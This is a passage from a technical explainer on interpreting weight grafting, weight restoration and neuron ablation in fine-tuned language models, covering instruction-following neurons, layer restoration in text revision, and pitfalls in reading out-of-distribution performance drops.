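3. **A layer.** They added each vector to the base model's residual stream and kept the one that best made the base model follow the instruction. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, they used layer 17.
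4. **A score.** The anchor score F is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that position and layer and the chosen vector.

The effect of a neuron is the share of the gap in F that its fine-tuned weights close, averaged over prompts:

E = average of [F(base with the neuron grafted) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

If the anchor score is 0.20 in the base model, 0.80 in the fine-tuned model and 0.23 after grafting one neuron, that neuron closes 5% of the gap.

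The anchor score lets Sun and colleagues compare very small effects, but it has two limitations. Neurons after the anchor layer can't affect the score, so the team judged those by how close they brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the fine-tuned model's. The method also needs a vector that reliably produces the behaviour. The team chose these six kinds of instruction because the vectors for the rest of IFEval were too weak, so the results may not hold for instructions that a model represents less simply.

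### How accurate the gradient approximation is

Measuring E exactly requires a separate graft for every neuron. Sun and colleagues mostly used an approximation instead:

approximate E = average of [Σ (θ_ft − θ_base) × slope of F] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

The approximation is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations. The sum runs over all the neuron's weights, and the slopes come from the base model. The table compares the approximation with exact grafting, averaged over the six tasks, on three graphics cards.

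| Model | Time, exact | Time, approximate | Overlap between the two lists of top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The approximation is informative, since two random lists of 1,000 neurons would overlap by less than 1%. But in the two larger models, it misses about half of the top 1,000 neurons found by exact grafting. For the top 20 attention heads, the overlap was 66–68% in all three models.

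The supplement shows that this matters for the main results. The team ranked neurons directly from the approximation and ran exact grafts of single neurons in only a few cases, to compare speed and accuracy. The evidence that a particular neuron stores an instruction is therefore weaker than the evidence for a whole group, which the team tested by intervening on the model.

The approximation is based on small, separate changes, so it can underestimate changes that work together. In an extreme case, rare among real neurons, a neuron's activation and output vector are both zero in the base model and large after fine-tuning. Slightly changing only its input weights has no effect because its output vector is zero, and changing only its output weights has no effect because its activation is zero. All the slopes are therefore zero, even though grafting the whole neuron could have a large effect.

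Even exact values of E measure one neuron at a time, so they can miss neurons whose fine-tuned weights help only in combination.

### Comparing ablation with grafting

Sun and colleagues ablated groups of top-ranked components to see whether performance fell, and grafted them into the base model to see whether performance improved. They call the second test restoration because it restores the fine-tuned behaviour, whereas weight restoration in this section means restoring the pre-fine-tuning weights. The main comparison used the instruction to write in capital letters.

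Ablating a few of the attention heads with the highest activation scores greatly reduced performance, but grafting those heads into the base model recovered little of it. Like group B in the example above, these heads are needed but can't produce the behaviour without other fine-tuned changes. Early neurons with high weight scores had large effects both when ablated and when grafted. Neurons after the anchor layer did too, but later heads recovered little when grafted.

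From this, Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons recognise the instruction and write a signal, heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output. To check the link between the early neurons and the heads, they traced which neurons' weight changes would best supply the top 20 heads. On average, 34–37% of the neurons they found this way were also among those with the highest weight scores. This supports the link, but the two rankings aren't fully independent, because both multiply the same weight changes by closely related slopes.

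The meaning of the comparison depends on how Sun and colleagues ablated the neurons. They write that ablation uses "the same replacement operator" as grafting, which suggests that they restored the neurons' base weights. But the formula for that operator covers only copying fine-tuned weights into the base model, so it doesn't settle what replaced an ablated neuron. The supplement also calls the ablations "knockout", which many researchers use to mean zeroing.

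If the team restored base weights, the drop in performance measures what instruction tuning added to those neurons. If they zeroed the neurons, the drop also includes whatever the neurons contributed before tuning. Zeroing would therefore make a neuron look essential to following instructions even if tuning had only raised its contribution from 5.0 to 5.2. The grafting results avoid this problem because they involve only the fine-tuned changes.

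Grafting also gives some evidence that the groups are specific to particular instructions. When the team grafted 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction, the base model usually improved most on that instruction, with smaller improvements on some others. General damage can't explain a specific improvement as easily as it can explain a loss. Grafting the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following ability in all three model sizes, and groups chosen by weight scores worked better than those chosen by activation scores.

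### Early neurons that cause a sudden collapse together

Sun and colleagues report that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the whole behaviour. When they removed later neurons, performance declined more gradually as the ablated group grew.

One explanation is that the early neurons jointly produce a signal that must exceed some threshold for later layers to respond to the instruction. Removing a few early neurons would leave the signal above the threshold, but removing a few more would push it below. Later neurons might instead promote particular words or capital letters, so that each removal does a little more damage. Their output vectors were easier to relate to specific tokens, as we would expect if they were closer to producing the text.

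IFEval accuracy could itself create part of the same pattern. Each answer either passes or fails, so an answer that is supposed to be in capital letters fails if even one word is in lower case. A steady loss of signal could therefore leave accuracy nearly unchanged for a while and then make most answers fail at about the same time. The more gradual decline for later neurons suggests that the measure doesn't explain all of the pattern, but those neurons may have started further from the point where answers begin to fail.

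As with other ablation curves, removing the neurons in reverse order would help show whether only one or two of them cause the collapse. Plotting the anchor score instead of accuracy would show whether the signal itself disappears suddenly or gradually.

### Restoring whole layers in a text-revision task

Weight restoration also works on larger parts of a model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models revise a text when a program reports exactly what is still wrong. In the restoration experiments, a model had to reach an exact word count while keeping certain words. After each draft, the program reported how many words to add or remove, and the model had up to eight attempts to fix it.

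One study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It restored blocks of consecutive layers in the instruction-tuned models to their base weights. These included attention, MLP and normalization weights, so the results don't identify individual neurons. The controls included a sham restoration, which left the weights unchanged, and restoring scattered layers with the same number of weights.

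They also grafted the same blocks into the base models, often along with the output weights (the final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits). The table covers two blocks of layers in Gemma, without the output weights. Each restoration covers 480 tasks. For the grafts, the direction of the edit comes from 96 fixed drafts, and the number of successes comes from 120 separate tasks.

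| | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–41 |
|---|---|---|
| **Restored in the instruction-tuned model** | | |
| Change in success rate, percentage points | −29.8 | −22.9 |
| Change in final error, words | +80.5 | +118.8 |
| Change in share of runs that repeat a draft, percentage points | +23.1 | −38.5 |
| **Grafted into the base model** | | |
| Edits in the right direction (base model: 51.0%) | 75.0% | 36.5% |
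| Successful revisions out of 120 (base model: 1) | 8 | 2 |

Restoring either block did severe damage, but grafting the two blocks into the base model had different effects. Layers 21–30 gave the base model part of the ability to revise, while layers 31–41 made its edits go in the right direction less often. A researcher who used only restoration would miss this difference and might conclude that both blocks contain the ability. The fine-tuned changes in layers 31–41 may help only when earlier layers have changed too.

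The graft of layers 21–30 is still weak evidence about where the ability is located. A control graft of scattered layers and the output weights raised the share of edits in the right direction to 63.5%, so some of the benefit came from adding fine-tuned weights in general. The grafting results also come from the first round of experiments, and the team had not finished the confirmation test.

In Qwen3 8B, restoration and grafting led to opposite conclusions about the fine-tuned layers, which helped the instruction-tuned model but made the base model worse. The share of edits that increased the error rose by 62 percentage points when layers 0–8 were restored and by 21 points when layers 9–17 were restored. It also rose, by 28 and 31 points respectively, when each block was grafted into the base model together with the output weights.

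The Llama results show that a graft can improve one part of a behaviour without transferring all of it. On 96 fixed drafts, the base model edited in the right direction 24 times. Grafting layers 8–15 raised this to 57, and grafting the output weights raised it to 45. Grafting both raised it to 78, exactly the sum of the baseline and the separate gains of 33 and 21. But the edits were often the wrong size, and the model with both grafts succeeded on only 10 of 120 complete revision tasks.

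Jiang and colleagues also copied activations between the two Llama models while the models processed the feedback. Inserting activations from the instruction-tuned model made the base model edit in the right direction 21–29 percentage points more often, but the size of the edits again got worse. None of the copied activations met the researchers' criteria for carrying the behaviour in both directions.

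## Reading performance drops on out-of-distribution test data

A fine-tuned model can learn general skills, but it can also learn rules that work only on data like its training set. Suppose a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It could compare their meanings, or answer "yes" whenever they share most of their words. Both methods work on most ordinary examples, but only the first works for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

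Researchers test ablated models on out-of-distribution (OOD) data to find out whether a group of neurons supports a general skill or a habit that only helps on familiar data. The group may support part of a general skill if removing it lowers scores on both kinds of data, or a habit if only the score on familiar data falls. Both conclusions can easily be wrong, mainly because many models have low OOD scores even before ablation.

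### Models that match on familiar data and differ elsewhere

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then pruned half of the model's components, using an optimizer to choose a set whose removal would change the model's predictions as little as possible. The optimizer could remove attention heads or whole MLP layers, but it only ever removed heads. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

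All 12 pruned models scored within about 3 points of the full model on new MNLI examples. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts such as counting shared words. On pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", scores ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One pruned model scored 50.2% on these pairs and 19.5% on pairs that swap subject and object, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%, a difference that was not visible in their MNLI scores.

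Nine attention heads remained in every pruned model, even in those that had lost 70% of their components and failed almost every HANS test. Four of the nine attended to words that appear in both sentences, so they seemed to be the source of the shortcut. If they were, removing them from the full model might raise OOD scores. The table shows the results in percent correct.

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Added phrase ("by the manager") | "If" clause | Reported belief |
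|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three of the nine together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing three attention heads lowered the model's score by 2.9 points on MNLI and by 83.1 points on swapped pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads use the word-overlap information from these heads to make finer judgments, so the same three heads support both the word-overlap shortcut and those finer judgments. They found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may behave differently. Their experiments don't cover individual MLP neurons.

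They describe the effects of the three heads as superadditive, meaning that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects. This is true for the first two kinds of HANS pair, where the joint effects are 83.1 points (against a sum of 75.8) and 62.4 points (against 59.9), but not for the other two. For reported beliefs, the single effects add up to 40.9 points, but the intact model scored only 33.4, so it couldn't have lost that much.

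The correct answer to every pair in these HANS columns is "doesn't follow", so a model that always applied the word-overlap shortcut would score 0%. The ablated model's score of 3.6% therefore means that it consistently applied the shortcut, since a model that guessed would score far higher. Gains are hard to interpret because a model that always answered "doesn't follow" would score 100%. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised the "if" score by 8.1 points, but the model may simply have become more likely to give that answer. Testing similar pairs whose correct answer is "follows" would help to settle this.

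### Four ways to state the same drop

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A model answers two-choice questions, so guessing scores 50%. Fine-tuning greatly improves the model's score on familiar data but barely changes it on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A researcher then restores a group of neurons to the weights they had before fine-tuning, which produces a hybrid model.

| | Familiar data | OOD data |
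|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 55 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned model | 90 | 60 |
| Hybrid | 80 | 52 |
| Drop from restoring the group, in points | 10 | 8 |
| Drop as a share of the fine-tuned score | 11% | 13% |
| Drop as a share of the advantage over guessing | 25% | 80% |
| Drop as a share of the gain from fine-tuning | 29% | 400% |

Ablating the group lowers the score by slightly more points on familiar data, but on OOD data it removes more than three times as large a share of the model's advantage over guessing. If a paper reported only one of these rows, its choice of row would determine whether the group seemed to matter more on familiar or OOD data, so it should give every model's raw scores and the score for guessing.

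Expressing a drop as a share of the full score is especially misleading when two models start from different levels. Suppose one model scores 70% on a four-choice test and another scores 40%. An ablation that removes half of each model's advantage over guessing leaves them with 47.5% and 32.5%. The first has lost 32% of its score and the second only 19%, so the weaker model looks more robust. Tanwar and colleagues report relative decreases like these. They found that instruction-tuned and medical models withstood the removal of 1% of their neurons better than base models did, but relative decreases depend on each model's starting score as well as on the damage.

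Different metrics can cause the same confusion. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) measures performance on its main tasks with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and measures out-of-distribution performance with accuracy, which doesn't. If a test has two choices, each correct half the time and chosen by the model half the time, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. A small-looking drop in accuracy from 60% to 52% is then a nearly total drop in kappa, from 0.20 to 0.04.

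### Floors, ceilings and thin margins

The fine-tuned model in the example can lose 40 points on familiar data before its score falls to chance (50%), but only 10 points on OOD data. If one group of neurons is moderately important for the OOD task and another is essential, removing either could bring the score close to 50%, and the test would then show no difference between them.

Li and Subramani encountered this problem when they tracked the effects of ablation during the pre-training of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. The intact model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training, and they found the drops hard to interpret. An OOD test is more informative if the intact model does clearly better than guessing, even if that means using easier questions.

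Accuracy near 100% can also hide damage. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify images, including financial charts. They then restored some of its attention weights to their values before fine-tuning and tested it on the kinds of images it had been fine-tuned on. Accuracy on charts stayed at 98.5%, but the average gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrank. The fine-tuned values of those weights alone also produced much of the gain in accuracy. With all the other weights restored instead, accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 13.6% before fine-tuning.

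The same damage lowers accuracy more on OOD data when the model's logit margins are smaller there. Suppose removing a group of neurons lowers the correct answer's logit margin by 1 on every question. If the model had margins above 3 on all the familiar questions it answered correctly, its familiar score stays at 90%. If 10% of OOD questions had margins between 0 and 1, its OOD score falls from 60% to 50%, which erases its entire advantage over guessing. Comparing the average change in margin would show that the ablation had the same effect on both sets of questions.

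### When the hybrid is worse than both parents

In the example, fine-tuning raised the OOD score by only 2 points, from 58 to 60, but restoring the group lowered it by 8 points. Losing the gain from fine-tuning therefore can't explain the whole drop.

The hybrid scores 52, less than either the pre-trained or the fine-tuned model. It has every fine-tuned change except those in the restored group, so adding these changes to the pre-trained model must lower its OOD score by 6 points. There are at least two possible reasons. The changes may encourage a habit that lowers OOD performance, which the restored group's fine-tuned weights normally suppress. Or the two sets of weights may work badly together because the combination was never trained. In both cases, it would be wrong to say that the group "contains" 80% of the model's OOD skill.

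The pre-trained model's OOD score is essential, because a researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model and the hybrid would miss all this. It can be surprisingly high. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) trained image models on sketches and tested them on photographs, paintings and clip art. In their first comparison, none of the existing robust fine-tuning methods beat the pre-trained model on the unfamiliar images.

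A drop expressed as a share of the fine-tuning gain is a negative percentage if fine-tuning lowers the OOD score, and it can be very large if the gain is tiny. Panigrahi and colleagues' measure for grafts, which divides the improvement from grafting by the improvement from fine-tuning, has the same problem. Liao and colleagues use similar ratios, but checked that fine-tuning had improved the model on every measure in all five settings. When the gain is close to zero, it is better to report the drop in points and leave out the ratio.

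### Neurons chosen on familiar data only

The neurons that rank highest on a set of examples rank there partly by luck. Ablating them will usually have a smaller effect on any new examples, even ones from the familiar distribution, so a smaller drop on OOD data isn't enough to show that the neurons carry a habit. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing neurons with one half of the familiar data and measuring the drop on the other half.

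Choosing neurons this way still misses those that matter only on OOD data. Bhaskar and colleagues' optimizer kept nearly all of BERT's performance on MNLI while removing heads that the model needed for HANS. None of the models they found with more than 30% of components removed did as well as the full model on the OOD tests.

A remedy is to test for a double dissociation between familiar and OOD data, using some of the OOD data to choose a second group of neurons and the rest for testing. If ablating each group mainly affects performance on the kind of data used to choose it, the model probably relies on partly different neurons for the two kinds. If ablating either group lowers both scores, the model is more likely to use a shared skill, although general damage to the model would look similar.

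*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, removing the top 0.1% of neurons for each domain. Accuracy in a domain always fell more when its own neurons were removed than when another domain's were. The result held for zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with values from altered prompts. This is a useful check because off-distribution activations could otherwise account for part of the damage.

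The choice of OOD test matters too. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* describes ablating the most active neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two labelling tasks, toxicity and sentiment. Removing 10 neurons clearly lowered performance on those tasks but hardly changed accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. The paper concludes that the neurons are task-specific. But ARC tests a different ability, so the result can't show whether the neurons help the model recognise toxic text in general or only in one dataset. Testing that would require toxicity examples from another source.

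The same experiment shows why ablating larger groups requires a random control. When the researchers removed 30 or more neurons, ARC accuracy fell substantially whether they chose the neurons by activation or at random. A drop in ARC accuracy after removing that many neurons is therefore not evidence about the selected neurons in particular.

### Lost skill or lost answer format

Many tests ask a model to write an answer and mark it wrong if the scorer can't parse it. An ablated model may know the answer but reply with a long explanation, the wrong label or nothing at all. Out-of-distribution questions make this more likely if their format is also unfamiliar.

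Suppose the OOD test in the example has 200 questions. The hybrid's score of 52% means it got 104 right. If it gave a readable answer to only 160 questions, it was right on 65% of those, more than the fine-tuned model's 60%. The hybrid's 8-point drop could then come entirely from lost formatting. But the 160 questions might have been easier than the other 40, so scoring only the readable answers isn't a complete solution. A better test compares the logits of the two permitted answers, which gives a choice on every question.

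Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, measured format errors separately while fine-tuning models on a card game. The model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The Llama model they studied had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its OOD accuracy kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule continued to improve. Format errors hardly changed after checkpoint 50, so they are unlikely to explain the decline.

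A shift towards one answer can also look like lost skill. If 60% of the correct answers on a test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% whatever the questions are. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those where it is "no" would reveal the shift.

### Noise in small test sets

With 200 questions, the fine-tuned model's OOD score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 67%. Its advantage over guessing could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, so the 80% estimate of the lost share is very uncertain. The 2-point gain from fine-tuning is a difference of only four questions.

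A drop can be measured more precisely than this suggests, because both models answer the same questions. The precision depends on how many answers changed. The table shows two ways the hybrid's 8-point drop could arise.

| Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 3 to 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 8 | −1 to 17 |

In the second case, the ablation changed 84 answers, and the net loss of 16 correct answers could be due to chance. Even in the first case, the test is too small to show that the 8-point out-of-distribution drop differs from the 10-point drop on familiar data. Li and Subramani used tests of this size, with 200 held-out examples per task. Ten times as many questions would make the confidence intervals about a third as wide.

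Liao and colleagues calculated their intervals with a paired bootstrap. They drew a new test set at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and scored both models on it. They did this 2,000 times and used the spread of the accuracy drops as the interval. With 2,000 test images, restoring the MLP weights of one flower classifier lowered accuracy by 4.95 points, with an interval from 4 to 6. They had decided to count drops below 5 points as small, so even with this many images they couldn't tell whether this drop qualified.

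Low scores need particular care. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), which also uses a card game with changed rules, reports that further training with reinforcement learning raised OOD accuracy from 8.97% to 15.38% in a Llama model and from 17.09% to 19.66% in a Qwen model. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 234 questions, in which case the Qwen model gained only six correct answers.

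The same paper describes a weight restoration method that acts on whole matrices instead of neurons. A weight matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength. Restoring the directions with the top 20% of strengths, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70–80% of OOD performance. This suggests that changes in a limited part of the model caused much of the loss. But with so few correct answers, a handful of questions could change that percentage considerably.

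### Comparing the drop with matched random groups

Restoring any group of neurons might harm a model that already performs poorly on OOD data. A researcher can measure this by restoring random groups matched to the selected one. For example, the random groups might lower the score on average from 90 to 88 on familiar data and from 60 to 54 on OOD data.

| | Familiar data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
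| Fine-tuned model | 90 | 60 |
| Matched random groups restored, average | 88 | 54 |
| Selected group restored | 80 | 52 |
| Extra drop from the selected group, in points | 8 | 2 |
| Extra drop as a share of the advantage over guessing | 20% | 20% |

Most of the drop on out-of-distribution data now seems to come from general disruption. Beyond that disruption, ablating the selected group removes 20% of the model's advantage over guessing on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, so the apparent contrast between 25% and 80% disappears.

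Li and Subramani use a similar correction. They take the accuracy after removing a matched random group, subtract the accuracy after removing the group being studied, and divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. In the example, this gives 8/90, or 9%, on familiar data and 2/60, or 3%, on OOD data. The formula removes the general damage, but its denominator still includes the accuracy expected from guessing, so the group looks less important on OOD data even though the shares of the advantage are equal.

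The comparison needs the range of the random groups' scores as well as their average, because the scores may vary widely. The selected group's OOD score of 52 would stand out if 19 random groups all scored between 53 and 55, but not if their scores ranged from 50 to 58. The comparison should also use the same OOD questions for every group, so that differences between questions don't add noise.

Bhaskar and colleagues report that removing a single head outside their nine changed each score by less than a point on average. The 41-point effect of removing one head is therefore very unlikely to come from general damage to the model. For the three heads removed together, the equivalent control would be to remove random sets of three heads from the same layers.

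### When removal raises the OOD score

Removing neurons or undoing part of fine-tuning can also improve performance on unfamiliar data, because fine-tuning may have added behaviors that don't transfer or weakened abilities that the pre-trained model already had. Jin and colleagues found signs of this outside the card game when they continued to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B on reasoning problems. Its average on familiar mathematics tests rose from 59.7% to 62.5%, while its average on six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.1%.

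The clearest gains from weight restoration come from the sparse grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), which keep a tiny share of RoBERTa's fine-tuned weights and return the rest to their pretrained values. The researchers also tested the grafted models on tasks related to the one used for fine-tuning. QNLI pairs questions with possible answers, and MNLI and SNLI pair statements. MPQA contains opinions from news articles, and SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews. Each out-of-distribution test had two possible labels.

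| Share of weights kept at fine-tuned values | QNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SNLI | MPQA (familiar) | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 88.9 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| 1% | 86.5 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 88.9 | 81.7 | 79.8 |
| 0.01% | 84.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 83.7 |

Restoring nearly all the weights lowered the QNLI score by 3.3 points but raised the SNLI score by 18. The SNLI gain is much larger than the variation between training samples, which was about 3 to 6 points. The gain depended on the size of the distribution shift, and grafting gave little or no advantage when the new data were similar to the training data, as with SST-2 and film reviews from IMDb.

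Panigrahi and colleagues argue that the grafts capture a core skill and leave out details of the training set. The small number of weights doesn't fully explain the benefit, since SNLI accuracy was 66.4% when they trained only the selected weights, starting from the pre-trained model, but 57.4% when they trained only the model's bias terms. Some of the benefit may come from staying closer to the pre-trained model, whichever weights are involved, because setting every weight partway between its pre-trained and fine-tuned values also improved OOD scores. This method did worse than grafting on one pair of tasks and better on another.

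Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, raised scores by removing MLP neurons from larger models. They suspected that some neurons push a model towards confident answers through habits from earlier data that don't suit a new task. Their method has three steps:

1. Take ten examples from the new task and estimate how much each neuron raises the model's top logit, whether or not the top answer is correct.
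2. Choose a layer and remove between 5% and 40% of its neurons, starting with the most influential.
3. Repeat this for every layer and percentage, and keep the version that gets the most of the ten examples right.

Pruning raised the scores of three instruction-tuned models on all six tasks in the main comparison. The table shows four of the tasks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | MMLU (school and professional subjects) | SST-2 (sentiment) | COPA (cause and effect) |
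|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.2 | 63.5 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Random neurons removed | 75.2 | 63.5 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Selected neurons removed | 82.4 | 66.8 | 92.1 | 95.2 |

Ten examples are very few for choosing among about 256 combinations of layer and percentage. If every combination had an accuracy of 80%, about 27 of them would get all ten right by luck. But Ali and colleagues measured the final scores on separate test questions, so luck on the ten examples can't account for the improvement. The result was also stable across five random choices of the ten examples, with BoolQ accuracy averaging 82.9% and a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

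The random control is less convincing. A fair control would search the same layers and percentages with random neurons and keep the best result, but the paper describes no such search. Random pruning also left four of Llama's six scores unchanged to two decimal places, which is surprising if it removed at least 5% of a layer, or more than 700 neurons.

It is also unclear whether the removed neurons caused behaviour specific to another dataset. Ali and colleagues chose the neurons, the layer and the percentage using examples from the task on which they then tested the model. The experiment therefore shows that pruning can adapt a model to a task, but not that the pruned model generalises better to other data. The removed neurons might, for instance, have biased the model towards "yes" on BoolQ. Counting each answer before and after pruning would test this, and running the model pruned for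 BoolQ on the other five tasks would show whether the improvement extends beyond BoolQ.
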